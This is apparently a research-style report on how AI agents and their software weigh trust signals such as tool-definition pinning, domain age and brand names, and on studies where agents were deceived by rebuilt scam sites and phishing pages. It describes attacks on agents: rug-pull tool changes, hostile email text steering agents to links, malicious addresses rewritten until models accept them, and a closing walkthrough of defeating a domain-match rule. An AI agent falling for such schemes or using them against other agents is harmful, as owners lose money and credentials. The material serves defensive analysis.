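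A daily rate of change is a bad basis for deciding how long an approval should last, because a minority of servers account for most of the changes. On a typical day, 1.465% of servers changed. If changes were spread randomly across servers, 35.8% would have changed after 30 days (1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30). Bharti measured 11.9%, because the same servers kept changing. Similarly, the estimated 19 name-server changes a year among 100 suppliers may come from far fewer than 19 firms.

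New entries also changed most often. The rate fell from 38.0 changes per 1,000 servers a day in the first week after a server appeared to 6.9 by the tenth week, and it still fell by about two thirds when Bharti followed a fixed group of servers. This helps explain why Kraishan found that, among servers that changed at all, the median first change came on the day the server appeared. Publishers correcting new listings would produce that pattern, so it is probably a poor guide to servers that a firm approves months after they are listed.

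A server's history affects how much a change should worry an agent. In Bharti's data, 31.2% of the servers that changed in the first half of the period changed again in the second half, compared with 4.4% of the servers that had not changed in the first half. A new entry from a server that has stayed the same for a year is more unusual than one from a server that publishes every week.

Bharti also counted 778 cases in which a name disappeared and came back, only 12 of them with a different description. The registry ties each name to a GitHub account or to a domain the publisher controls, so a stranger would need that account or domain to take over a name, perhaps by registering a lapsed domain. Bharti's data do not include who owned the names.

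### Same version, different answers

Neither registry study observed what the tools did when somebody used them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, sent fixed test requests to 59 read-only tools on 16 published servers, stored the answers, and repeated the same requests eleven times over eleven weeks. The servers' version numbers never changed, but seven tools drifted further than their normal variation. Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice in any of them:

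- Three weather tools gave new readings because the weather had changed.
- A tool that recommends Amazon documentation drifted steadily until, after 55 days, its answers had reached the maximum distance from the original ones. Two other tools on the same server did not change at all.
- Three tools worded their error messages differently after the researchers reinstalled them at the same version. The servers relied on an outside library and accepted a range of its versions, and the reinstallation picked a different one.

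A tool's behaviour can change while its version number stays the same, even when nobody is trying to deceive. The change can come from the online service behind the tool or from software the tool depends on.

A valid request to a service can change meaning between versions. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, tested the official GitHub server's tool for creating code repositories. When a request gives only the new repository's name, version 1.3 creates a public repository and version 1.4 creates a private one. An agent that wants a private repository may therefore read version 1.4's definition and leave out the privacy setting. If the operator returns to version 1.3 while the request waits for approval, the repository will be public. Kim and Kang reproduced this with a standard system for replacing software on a group of servers, and every request held during the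 change created a public repository.

Stating in the request that the repository should be private would have prevented this, because both versions created a private one when told to. Agents should spell out any setting that affects money, access or privacy, even if the default looks right. This doesn't always work. An older version of Microsoft's Azure server ignored the setting that controls public network access.

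Kim and Kang also found versions that behaved differently even though their definitions were the same for the purposes of the request. One release of a database server changed data while in read-only mode, and a later release refused the same request. An agent that compared only the definitions would have missed the difference.

### Pinning step by step

Suppose Harwick runs an MCP server with a tool called place_order, and the firm's owner has just approved it. The agent's software could pin the tool as follows:

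1. It records the server's host name and requests the tool's full definition, including its description and input fields.
2. It puts the definition into a standard form, for example by sorting the fields, so that identical definitions always produce identical text.
3. It computes a hash of that text and stores it with the version number and the permissions the owner granted.
4. Before each later call, it requests the definition again, repeats the calculation, and compares the host name and hash with the stored ones.
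5. If they match, the call goes ahead. If not, the software holds the call, shows the owner the old and new versions, and asks for a new approval.

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes a similar procedure that also checks the provider's signature, requires approval of every new version, and lets the firm decide what to do when a server presents an older version than the approved one. The GitHub case is a good reason to stop then too.

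The second step is easy to get wrong. Bharti at first counted 781 outdated descriptions in a scanner's records, but 34 were false alarms because one program had removed spaces at the ends of the text before hashing it and the other had not.

A mismatch proves only that the recorded item is different now. It does not show who changed it or why, and a corrected spelling mistake changes the hash as surely as a hidden instruction does. A match proves little about anything the software did not record:

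| What the software records | What a mismatch shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Host name | Requests now go to a different host | A new operator or new code at the same host |
| Hash of the installed package | The package's own code is different | Changes in outside libraries or online services |
| Hash of the tool definition | The description or input fields changed | New behaviour behind the same definition |
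| Answers to test requests | The tool answers those requests differently | Other requests, and effects that don't appear in an answer |

Bhatt and colleagues' example of a rug pull falls into the third row. A user approves a tool that changes the desktop wallpaper. The provider later alters the server program so that it also uploads financial documents, but keeps the tool's name and version number. If the tool's definition also stays the same, its hash will still match. Bhatt and colleagues propose including a hash of the technical contract for the service behind the tool, but a provider can change what the code does without changing the contract.

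Pinning also depends on the service being trustworthy when the owner approved it. If an attacker already controlled Harwick's server then, every later match would show only that the attacker's version hadn't changed.

### What pinning costs

The burden of pinning depends on how often legitimate changes trigger the check. They would rarely trigger a host name check, since Kraishan found only 441 moves across the registry. Registry descriptions change more often, at about two per 1,000 servers a day in Bharti's data. A firm using 20 average servers would see about 15 such changes a year, and probably fewer if its servers were well established. Tool definitions may well change even more often. An owner who gets too many approval requests may start approving them without reading them.

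A safety check done by somebody else can also be out of date. In a scanning service that Bharti operates, 4% of the current verdicts applied to a description that the registry no longer published. About half of these were already out of date when issued, because the service had used an old copy of the registry. A firm should check that the scanned text matches the text it is about to use.

Exact pinning can also block harmless calls. Kim and Kang tested six requests that were waiting when a version changed. Under the new version, the effects of three would have stayed private, and the effects of the other three would have become public. Allowing only the original version blocked all six requests, while approving the new version for everything let through all six, including the three harmful ones. Their method uses the source code to work out what each request would do under the new version.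 It completed the three safe requests and blocked the others, but it needs an expert to write and review a profile for each tool. Four such profiles handled 29 of 32 official releases without changes, and the other three releases went to a person for review.

ProbeID checks whether a tool still behaves as it did when the owner approved it. At approval, the software sends the tool up to 512 test requests and stores the answers. Before a later use, it repeats some or all of them and scores the average difference from 0 (the same) to 1 (completely different). It refuses the tool if the score exceeds the tool's normal variation plus √(ln 40 / 2m), where m is the number of tests. This extra margin allows for chance and shrinks as the number of tests grows, from 0.24 for 32 tests to 0.06 for 512.

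One altered tool in the experiment converted speeds wrongly. When partly correct answers counted as partly the same, the measured difference was 0.16, so the tool passed with 32 tests and failed with 512. When any difference in an answer counted as a complete mismatch, the measured difference was 0.81, so 32 tests were enough to detect the change. The stricter scoring needs fewer tests for a tool that always gives the same answer to the same request, but it is less suitable for a tool whose answers naturally vary.

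Chen and colleagues then tested the check with an agent on 16 tasks using mathematical, scientific, medical and unit-conversion tools. They replaced the servers with impostors that had identical definitions but gave some wrong answers. The table compares the impostors' results without the check, with the full check, and with a smaller check that used 32 tests and the stricter scoring.

| | No check | Full check | Cheaper check |
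|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers passed to the agent | 93 | 20 | 22 |
| Tasks affected, out of 16 | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 | 84 |
| Test requests sent | 0 | 126,428 | 8,412 |

All the wrong answers the cheaper check missed came from two tools. The tests for one requested data that didn't exist, so the real tool and the impostor returned the same error. The other accepted only seven different tests, none of which used the altered part.

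The benchmark scored every task as successful, with or without the check and with or without the impostors. This is weak evidence that the check's refusals are harmless, because the benchmark also scored tasks with wrong answers as successful. In one task, the check refused all seven of the agent's calls to the tested servers, and the benchmark still counted the task as a success.

The full check refused none of the genuine servers, but those servers had not changed. In a separate study of 38 tools, Chen and colleagues simulated honest updates. The check refused all 16 tools whose answers changed because of reworded error messages, and five of the seven local tools whose answers gained a new field. It accepted changes that affected only the format. After each refusal the firm would have to record new answers, which is risky to do automatically, without first confirming the update.

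The check worked less well on the real drift in the eleven-week study. A version with at most 32 tests refused only three of the seven tools that had changed. Three of the four it accepted had one stored test each. With one test, the allowed margin is larger than the biggest possible difference, so the check could not have refused them.

Testing can also be slow. A full check of a local tool takes under a second, but a check of a weather tool with only 96 tests takes about four minutes, partly because each call to the online weather service takes more than a second and a half. Tools that change something are harder to test. Chen and colleagues restrict testing to tools that only read data or to a sandbox, a separate copy where mistakes do no harm. The firm can't place 512 real orders for paper to test Harwick's place_order, so unless Harwick provides a sandbox, it can pin the tool's host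 name and definition but not its behaviour.

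## How much a signal should change the decision

Most new domains and most changes to a service's records are harmless. An agent that stopped at every one would rarely complete a payment, so it needs a way to decide how much each warning should count. It can use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability.

The rule uses three numbers. The base rate is the share of destinations that are malicious, whatever signals they show. The detection rate is the share of malicious destinations that show the signal, and the false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate ones that show it. The likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, and a signal with a ratio of 1 doesn't help the agent tell malicious destinations from legitimate ones.

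Bayes' rule is simplest with odds instead of probabilities. After seeing a signal, the agent multiplies its previous odds that the site is malicious by the signal's likelihood ratio to get the new odds.

### Ten malicious sites among 10,000

Suppose agents are about to use 10,000 destinations for the first time, and their software flags every domain under a week old. The example rests on these numbers, only two of which anyone has measured:

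| Quantity | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious destinations | 10 in 10,000 | Assumed |
| Malicious domains under a week old | 29.9% | Measured by Mashood and Nabeel |
| Legitimate domains under a week old | 1% | Assumed |
| Malicious domains containing a brand name | 8.4% | Measured by Mashood and Nabeel |
| Legitimate domains containing somebody else's brand name | 0.1% | Assumed |

The example also assumes that attackers registered all ten malicious domains, since the measured shares leave out hacked sites.

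The rule flags about 3 of the 10 malicious sites and about 100 of the 9,990 legitimate ones, so a flagged site is malicious about 3% of the time (3 ÷ 103). Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by the likelihood ratio of 29.9 (29.9% ÷ 1%) gives odds of about 0.03 to 1.

A site that the rule doesn't flag is only slightly less likely to be malicious than one that hasn't been checked. Seven of the 9,897 unflagged sites are malicious, so the chance falls from 0.1% to 0.07%.

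A second signal, a brand name in the domain, has a likelihood ratio of 84. The agent can multiply the two ratios if the signals are independent, meaning that among malicious sites, and likewise among legitimate ones, a young domain is no more likely than an old one to contain a brand name. The odds then become 29.9 × 84 ÷ 999, or about 2.5 to 1, so a site with both signals is malicious about 72% of the time. But only 2.5% of malicious sites have both (29.9% × 8.4%). Among a million destinations, both signals would appear on 25 of the 1,000 malicious sites and 10 legitimate ones.

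### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the example | Young domain is malicious | Young domain with a brand name is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 72% |
| The age rule catches every malicious site | 9.1% | 89% |
| 0.1% of legitimate domains are under a week old | 23% | 96% |
| 5% of legitimate domains are under a week old | 0.6% | 33% |
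| 1 destination in 10,000 is malicious | 0.3% | 20% |
| 100 destinations in 10,000 are malicious | 23% | 96% |

The base rate and the false-alarm rate affect the answer most because each could plausibly be ten times higher or lower than assumed. The detection rate is the only number measured for the age rule, and it affects the answer least because it can rise only from 29.9% to 100%.

Axelsson (1999) reached the same conclusion about software that detects network intrusions. He argued that false alarms limit its usefulness, and that it may need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000. Beznosov (2012), in *Intrusion Detection*, reproduces a later version of the calculation, in which 20 of a million daily records come from intruders. At that false-alarm rate, 66% of alarms are correct if the software catches all 20 records, and 58% are correct if it catches 70% of them. If the false-alarm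 rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are correct, even with perfect detection.

Phishing detectors are often tested on sets of pages that are half phishing, which makes their alarms look more reliable than they would be where phishing is rare. Li and colleagues' KnowPhish detector, for example, caught 86.9% of phishing pages and flagged 1.9% of legitimate ones, so 98% of its alarms were correct in their evenly split test. If one page in 1,000 were phishing, the same rates would make about 4% of its alarms correct.

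Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025), in *PhreshPhish*, trained several phishing detectors and tested them with different shares of phishing pages. When the best detector was set to catch 90% of the phishing pages, 86% of its alarms were correct if 5% of the pages were phishing, but only 16% were correct if 0.1% were. Their tests are somewhat harder than ordinary browsing because they removed some of the easiest phishing pages.

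### Signals that repeat each other

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only when the signals are independent, and many trust signals aren't. Suppose the agent also checks whether a domain's first certificate is under a week old, and this check has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the age rule. Multiplying the two ratios would raise the chance that the site is malicious from 3% to 47%. But a newly registered domain can't have a years-old certificate. If every young domain has a young certificate and no old domain does, checking the certificate adds no information and the chance is still 3%.

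Dependence between the two signals does the most harm among legitimate sites. New resellers and newly opened fan sites may well include a brand name more often than old sites do. If 1% of young legitimate domains contained somebody else's brand name, instead of 0.1%, the chance that a site with both signals is malicious would fall from 72% to 20%. Dependence among malicious sites can raise that chance instead. It would be 89% if every malicious domain with a brand name were also under a week old.

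Mashood and Nabeel report the two shares separately and don't report how many domains had both signals. Their other results suggest that malicious domains have many features in common. Of the maliciously registered domains, 77.9% were in batches of at least five that the same registrar sold on the same day. The largest batch had 2,168. Large registrars sell thousands of names a day, so five domains in a batch need not have the same buyer. But many of the names in these batches followed one pattern, such as 10jfr.top and 10jgr.top, which suggests that one program generated them. An agent that counted registrar, registration date and name pattern as three separate warnings would be counting one purchase three times.

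The remedy is to count how often both signals occur together in each group. Until somebody does this, an agent should use only the strongest signal from any one event.

### What nobody has measured about legitimate sites

No published study gives the false-alarm rates for the legitimate sites that agents visit, but registry figures allow a rough check on the assumed 1%. According to Verisign's *DNIB.com Reports Internet Has 401.6 Million Domain Name Registrations* (2026), customers registered 12.7 million new .com and .net names in the second quarter of 2026, and the total reached 179.1 million. That is nearly a million new names a week, so about 0.5% of .com and .net names are under a week old at any time. If that were the false-alarm rate, about 5% of flagged sites in the example would be malicious instead of 3%. But many registered names have no website, and an agent's false-alarm rate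 depends on which sites it visits.

To build a sample of benign domains for their study of registrars, Nosyk and colleagues collected names created over about six months, removed a million that were on two blocklists, and kept 19 million. So about one new domain in 20 had appeared on a blocklist. This is close to the example's answer for young domains, although the blocklists also cover spam and the domains were up to several months old.

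Popularity lists favour old, established sites, so they poorly represent ordinary legitimate ones. *MANTIS* reports that a detector trained only on such lists raises more false alarms, so its designers added newly seen and unpopular domains. Dalton and colleagues took most of their legitimate pages from the browsing records of more than six million people. That sample is more realistic, but it reflects browsing by people rather than agents.

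A firm that owns an agent can estimate a signal's false-alarm rate from its own records. Suppose it has used 300 suppliers that proved honest. It can check how old each supplier's domain was when it first used them. If none was under a week old, the false-alarm rate for flagging domains that new is probably below 1%. The firm can't estimate the base rate of malicious suppliers from the same records, because a firm with 300 suppliers may never have dealt with a malicious one.

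### Why an agent's base rate may differ

An agent's base rate, the share of sites it visits that are malicious, depends on how it finds them. A bookkeeper mostly returns to sites she knows. Chiao and Gibbs point out that agents go looking for new tools and experimental services, so an agent probably meets more malicious sites than she does, but also more legitimate sites on young domains. An agent that uses only addresses from its owner's approved list would have a very low base rate.

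Hostile text could raise the base rate much further. A language model processes instructions and data as the same kind of input, so a sentence in an email or on a web page can lead an agent to open a link. If such text sent the agents in the example to 90 more malicious sites, nearly 1% of their destinations would be malicious, ten times as many as before. If attackers chose old domains for all 90, the age rule would catch none of them, and the chance that an unflagged site is malicious would rise from 0.07% to about 1%.

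The agent's software should therefore record where each address came from and use a different base rate for each source. The rate should be low for an address in a signed contract and much higher for one in an unexpected email, because whoever wrote the email chose the address. Base rates in web traffic vary just as widely. In Li and colleagues' sample of traffic from Singapore, at least 6.8% of the pages were phishing.

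### What it costs to fake a signal

A signal's likelihood ratio can change once attackers learn that software relies on the signal. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when a signal can stay informative even though people adapt to it. In his model, employers can't see how productive applicants are but can see how much education they have. Education separates more productive workers from less productive ones only if it is harder or more expensive for the less productive ones to get.

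In Spence's example, employers pay 2 to workers with enough education and 1 to everyone else. A unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5. If employers require between 1 and 2 units, only the more productive workers gain by studying. If they require less than 1, everyone studies, so education no longer distinguishes the two groups.

A domain's age fails this condition, or nearly fails it. A month's wait does a fraudster little harm, because he can use earlier domains while the new ones age. A founder who wants to open this week loses a month of sales. The delay can therefore hurt the honest party more, the opposite of what Spence's condition requires. Spence classed a job applicant's age as an index, his term for a feature that a person can't alter. Domain age isn't an index, because anyone can buy an old domain.

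Old domains are cheap. Dynadot's *Q2 2026 Domain Intelligence Report* (2026) covers more than 54,000 resales on that registrar's marketplace. The median price was $18.87, and 88.9% of orders were under $50. The median was the same for names between one and 20 years old. Names that were brand new, or whose creation date had recently reset, sold for about 0.6 times as much, so a name up to 20 years old costs roughly $8 more than one of these. Prices can be far higher elsewhere. SIDN (2026), the registry for .nl, reports that the *Global Domain Report 2026*, published by InterNetX and Sedo, gives a median of $800 on Sedo's marketplace in 2025. But a fraudster who only needs an old creation date can buy the cheapest name available.

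Blocklists make up some of the difference, because a fraudster has to replace each listed domain, while an honest firm keeps its domain for years. Even so, one payment of €1,840 would buy about a hundred old names at Dynadot's median price. Phishers sometimes pay more than the median for a convincing name. Nosyk and colleagues found usps.bar on sale for $69 and suggest that price matters less to attackers with stolen credit cards.

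The signals below are listed from cheapest to most expensive to fake. The last three have no standard price, so their order is a judgement.

| Appearance | How a fraudster gets it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Valid certificate | Requests one from a free authority | Nothing |
| No brand name in the domain | Leaves it out | Nothing, but the name may fool fewer people |
| Domain a month old | Registers it and waits | First-year fee, often $2 or less |
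| Domain with a busy past | Registers a lapsed name | About $7 a name in So and colleagues' 2019 study |
| Domain many years old | Buys one | Median $18.87 at Dynadot |
| Company name in the certificate | Sets up a company or impersonates one | Paperwork, time and the risk of leaving a trace |
| Same private key as last time | Steals the key or buys the business | A break-in or the price of the business |
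| Same address as in the firm's contract | Takes over the supplier's site or alters the firm's records | A break-in |

Registrars have paid $10.97 wholesale for a .com name since 1 November 2026, according to MarketBeat's *VeriSign Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026), so fraudsters who pay $2 are using discounts or cheaper domain endings.

The last three signals deserve the most weight, though each is evidence on only one question. A company name in a certificate is evidence of who runs a site, but a registered company can still cheat its customers. Similarly, Spence noted that a characteristic can be informative for some jobs and not for others.

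Identity checks at registration are a bigger obstacle for fraudsters than for honest customers. But Nosyk and colleagues found that restrictions on who may register a domain lowered the odds of a malicious registration by only about 19%, which would reduce a 0.1% chance to 0.08%. They also warn that if every registry had such restrictions, attackers might steal identities or hack legitimate sites instead.

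Signal inversion would make the worked example's age rule nearly useless. If attackers learned to wait eight days and the rule caught only 3% of malicious sites, it would still raise the same hundred false alarms, so only about 0.3% of flagged sites would be malicious.

### Matching the check to the action

An agent that sees a warning can refuse, go ahead or ask its owner. Asking is worthwhile when the chance that the site is malicious is greater than the cost of asking divided by the loss that asking would prevent. Suppose each question takes €5 of the owner's time and a careful check always shows whether the site is malicious. The losses below are also assumed, except for the invoice.

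| Action | Loss at a malicious site | Ask if the chance is above | In the worked example, ask about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a page | €20 | 25% | Only sites with both signals |
| Paying the invoice | €1,840 | 0.27% | Any site with either signal |
| Logging in with a password that opens the firm's accounts | €10,000 | 0.05% | Every unfamiliar site |

The last row shows that these lookups are not always enough. A site with neither signal still has a 0.065% chance of being malicious, so the agent should ask before entering such a password even if both checks are clean. The high limit for reading applies only if the agent can do nothing else with what it reads. If text on the page can influence a later payment, the software needs a separate check at the time of payment.

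A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth having. If the agents made 10,000 first payments of €1,840 each and asked about every site with either signal, the owners would answer about 113 questions. That would cost about €570 and prevent between three and four fraudulent payments, worth about €6,600. A firm with 100 new payees a year would get about one question a year. But the owner may approve the payment without looking, because about 97% of these warnings are false. Axelsson expected security staff to ignore alarms that are mostly wrong.

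The time available for a decision also affects which signals suit which action. Dalton and colleagues left domain age out of their detectors because looking it up would take too long for a browser that has to decide within a few hundred milliseconds. An agent about to pay an invoice can wait several seconds for the lookup.

The right limit also depends on whom the agent serves. *SOK* (2019), a survey of phishing research, notes that an expert may lose more from a blocked legitimate email than from a phishing email that gets through, while the reverse may be true for a beginner. A firm whose bank refunds fraudulent card payments can accept more risk on a payment than on a password.

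### The burden on new businesses

The €5 in these calculations is the owner's cost. If the agent refuses instead of asking, most of the cost falls on the seller, who loses an order and may never find out why. In the worked example, an agent that refused every young domain would turn away about 100 legitimate sites to avoid three malicious ones.

Longer age limits cause more false alarms for each malicious site caught. Verisign's figures imply that about 2.3% of .com and .net names are under 30 days old, more than four times as many as are under a week old. In Mashood and Nabeel's data, extending the limit from a week to 30 days would raise the share of malicious domains caught from 29.9% to at most 50%. False alarms would more than quadruple, while the agent would catch at most 1.7 times as many malicious sites. The longer limit may still be worthwhile for a large payment if the agent asks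 its owner, but it is hard to justify for automatic refusals.

Some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when people can easily take new identities. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled a community whose members meet at random and gain by cheating a partner who cooperates. A cheat who can take a new name for free can escape a bad record by returning as a newcomer. They proved that if members sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better than one in which newcomers are treated poorly for a while. An entry fee would allow members to trust newcomers sooner, but it would keep out people who stand to gain little from joining, just as a costly certificate would keep out a very small merchant selling paper.

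Friedman and Resnick also mention a model in which new partners start with low stakes and build trust over time. An agent could do this by placing a small first order and paying with a single-use card number that has a low limit. This fits Spence's condition better than an age rule, since an honest supplier profits from filling a small order, while a swindler has to spend money on paper to pass. A patient swindler may still fill several small orders before taking payment for a large one, so the limit should rise slowly.

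## Whether agents notice and use the signals

The calculations so far assume that an agent looks up the signals and acts on what it finds. In experiments, agents fail to do so in three ways. Some go ahead without checking who runs the site. Some check but don't recognise the fraud. Others describe a warning sign and then pay anyway. A firm that owns an agent needs to know which of these failures its agent makes, because a lookup tool, for example, won't help an agent that identifies the risk and proceeds.

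### Agents whose only task is to judge a site

Agents use lookups when their whole task is to judge a site. In *ScamFerret*, Nakano, Koide and Chiba (2025) gave language models a web address and nine tools for reading the site, searching the web and social media, and fetching registration data, DNS records and logged certificates. The models chose which tools to use, and OpenAI's GPT-4 fetched the registration data for 99.5% of the 2,400 sites, half of which were scams.

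On the English-language sites, GPT-4 was right 97.2% of the time with the tools and 83.3% of the time with a single prompt containing only the address and the text of the first page. The difference can't be attributed entirely to the registration data, because the tools also let the model read more of the site and search for complaints about it. Models also differed in how much they relied on domain facts. GPT-4 cited them in its explanation for 77.8% of sites, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for 6.5%.

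GPT-4 sometimes misread what it found. It treated a hidden registrant as suspicious, although registrars now hide most registrants' names. It also sometimes took a lack of complaints about a site as a good sign. Of the 33 scams it missed, 14 were subdomains of stockfund.co, which was in the final stage of expiry at the time. GPT-4 reached different verdicts on different subdomains of stockfund.co.

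These tests date from April 2024, and newer models would probably do better. A more recent detector, *MemoPhishAgent* (2026), also lets its model search the web, for example to check whether a domain is legitimate. But a firm's agent is usually trying to pay an invoice or place an order, and hasn't been told to investigate the site.

### Errands on rebuilt scam sites

In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on errands such as booking a rental or buying an online course. Real scam sites are short-lived, and an agent might send them real money, so the researchers rebuilt 363 scam sites to run on their own computers. They used the pages they could recover from 88,009 reported addresses. The rebuilt sites cover 16 kinds of situation and 26 languages. The researchers built 53 legitimate sites in the same way.

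Every scam site in the study shows a clear sign of the fraud before the agent can take the final step, such as confirming a payment. One rental site, for example, asks for a $150 deposit to a private person and states that the deposit won't count towards the rent. On about half of the sites, the original page already contained the sign, at least in part. The researchers added signs to the rest, based on documented methods for that kind of fraud. The scams are therefore easier to spot than real ones that reveal nothing until after payment.

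Six models each attempted 377 tasks on the scam sites and 53 on the legitimate ones. At each step, the agent received a screenshot, the web address and a list of the page's text and controls. An agent counted as deceived if it took the final step, whatever it said about the site. In a separate test, the researchers asked the same models to look around each site and say whether it was a scam.

| Model | Deceived by scam sites | Stopped and warned the user | Completed legitimate tasks | Identified scams when asked | Called legitimate sites scams when asked |
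|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 100% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 96% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 100% | 98% | 6% |

GPT-5.6 Luna's low rate is partly due to errands it never finished. In 10% of its attempts on scam sites, it neither paid nor warned the user, mostly because of its own limitations.

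When asked directly, the models together identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had deceived them during an errand. This shows that they were usually able to recognise the fraud, but not that they had done so during the errand, because the question itself suggests that the site may be a scam.

Of the 363 scam sites, 186 deceived none of the six models and 13 deceived all of them. Sites that asked for money had about ten times the odds of deceiving an agent. Sites with a plausible domain under their own brand had 2.4 times the odds, and a check for imitation of known brands would not flag those domains.

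The experiment has several limits. Most of the six models are their makers' faster, cheaper ones, and the strongest models may do better. The agent always started on the site, so the test didn't cover how it chooses an address. The experiment also didn't compare agents with people. A language model judged whether the agent's final message contained a warning, although three other models agreed with it on 99% of messages. Some agents wrote that they suspected a test, most often Gemini 3.8 Flash, which did so in 70% of its attempts. Excluding all such attempts changed no rate by more than eight percentage points.

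### Agents that don't look

Agents in ScamWorld almost never looked for evidence beyond the page they were on. Wu and colleagues told Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash that they could consult other websites and gave them a search engine and several services for checking websites, but neither model used these in 100 attempts. Of the 492 attempts in which a site deceived the agent, the agent opened a page of terms, reviews or contact details on that site in only 13. The agent typically took the final step two actions after the sign of fraud appeared.

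The agents also relied little on the web address. When the researchers hid it, the share of attempts in which sites deceived the agent rose by only two percentage points. Agents cited the address alone in 3.2% of their warnings. They could do without it here because the evidence of fraud was on the page.

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 fictional services, including banks and shops. In the main test, the user gives the agent an address and asks it to log in. In half of the cases, the address or connection has a problem, such as a misspelled domain, the wrong domain ending, or the service's name in front of an unrelated domain. In most of these cases, the page looks the same as the genuine one and only the address differs.

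GPT-5.6 Luna fell for 6% of the credential-phishing sites in ScamWorld, but in CredLeakBench, with no safety guidance, it sent account information to 83.3% of the fraudulent pages. The experiments differ in other ways too, but the most likely explanation is that the model looks for signs of fraud on the page and doesn't check the address unless told to. Ahmed and colleagues similarly concluded that agents treated an address from the user or an email as approved and rarely checked it unprompted.

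The researchers then gave the agents a tool that compares an address with the organisation's official domain, and told them to use it before entering a password. The table shows the share of fraudulent pages that received account information and the share of legitimate logins that the agent didn't attempt.

| Model | Leaks, no guidance | Leaks, with the tool | Legitimate logins missed, no guidance | Legitimate logins missed, with the tool |
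|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% | 12.5% | 25.5% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% | 12.5% | 18.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% | 14.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% | 18.8% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% | 20.3% | 14.1% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 62.5% | 5.2% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.5% | 39.1% | 3.1% | 4.7% |

The tool reduced both kinds of error for four of the seven models, whereas most precautions in these experiments reduce one kind and increase the other. Checking the domain gives an agent a reason to go ahead when the domain is right and to stop when it is wrong. General advice to act safely and use good judgement did much less. With that advice, Opus 4.8 leaked 53.6% of the time, slightly more often than with no guidance.

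Many of the remaining leaks probably come from cases where the agent saw the correct domain over an unencrypted connection, which a comparison of domain names would not flag. These made up one in eight of the fraudulent cases, and Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 leaked in 12.5% of cases with the tool, the same proportion. It is debatable whether these cases belong with the other fraudulent ones, because the genuine organisation may well be running the site. However, somebody on the network could read the password or answer in the site's place.

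Like the supplier list suggested earlier, the tool covers only organisations whose official domain is already known. For other organisations, the available signals are registration age and reputation. No published experiment appears to have given an agent carrying out a user's task a tool for looking these up and then measured whether its decisions improved. Nakano and colleagues gave such tools only to agents whose job was to judge sites, and the checking services in ScamWorld went unused.

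The benefit of an age lookup to a working agent is therefore unknown. By the earlier estimate, a 30-day rule would stop a third to a half of listed malicious domains if the agent always ran the lookup and obeyed the result, but it would stop none if agents ignored the lookup as Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash ignored the checking services.

### Agents that look but don't recognise the fraud

An agent may also examine a malicious address and accept it. *MalURLBench* tested 12 models, none newer than 2025, on 61,845 malicious addresses that contained reassuring text, such as a subdomain or path describing the site as a popular food delivery service. The models accepted between 32.9% and 99.9% of them. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they were high partly because, when a model resisted the addresses for a given situation, the researchers rewrote them until the model accepted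 more. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest final rate, 32.9%, but its average before the rewriting was about 14%.

Later models may make the same kinds of mistakes. Reassuring phrases worked 71.5% of the time, and the names of well-known sites 60.9% of the time. The models accepted addresses ending in .link, .art or .dev more often than those ending in .com, although the ending is weak evidence of who runs a site. The researchers also trained a small model to filter addresses, which cut acceptance by an average of 81 points in situations it had not seen in training. Their measure counts only attacks, so it doesn't show how many legitimate addresses the filter would reject.

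What an agent recognises also depends on its owner's instructions. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) introduced PhishNChips, a test in which 11 models decided whether to follow the link in each of 2,000 emails under ten different sets of instructions, for a total of 220,000 judgements. Half of the emails were phishing. Their links came from public lists of real phishing pages, but Litvak made up the sender addresses and had a language model write the text. The test doesn't measure how often phishers send such emails.

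GPT-4o-mini missed under 1% of the phishing emails when its instructions put security first, but it also blocked about 83% of the legitimate emails. When the instructions described an assistant to a busy boss who values efficiency, it missed 97% of the phishing emails. Overall, the 11 models missed 7% of phishing emails and blocked 57% of legitimate ones under the security-first instructions, compared with 55% and 26% under the efficiency instructions. An owner could easily write efficiency instructions for an office assistant without thinking of them as a security decision.

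Litvak then gave the models more precise instructions. In ordinary phishing, the sender's address and the link usually belong to different domains, so he told the models to compare the two and decide mainly by whether they matched. GPT-4o-mini now caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate ones.

### How signal inversion defeats the rule

Signal inversion turned this rule against the agent. Suppose a fraudster wants the firm's agent to open a false invoice from Harwick:

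1. The firm's instructions tell the agent to compare the sender's domain with the link's domain and to treat a match as the main evidence of honesty.
2. The fraudster registers one domain, harwick-accounts.test, for about $10 a year.
3. He sends the email from billing@harwick-accounts.test and links to a page on harwick-accounts.test.
4. The agent compares the two domains and correctly finds that they match.
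5. Following its instructions, the agent treats the match as evidence that the email is honest, and opens the link.

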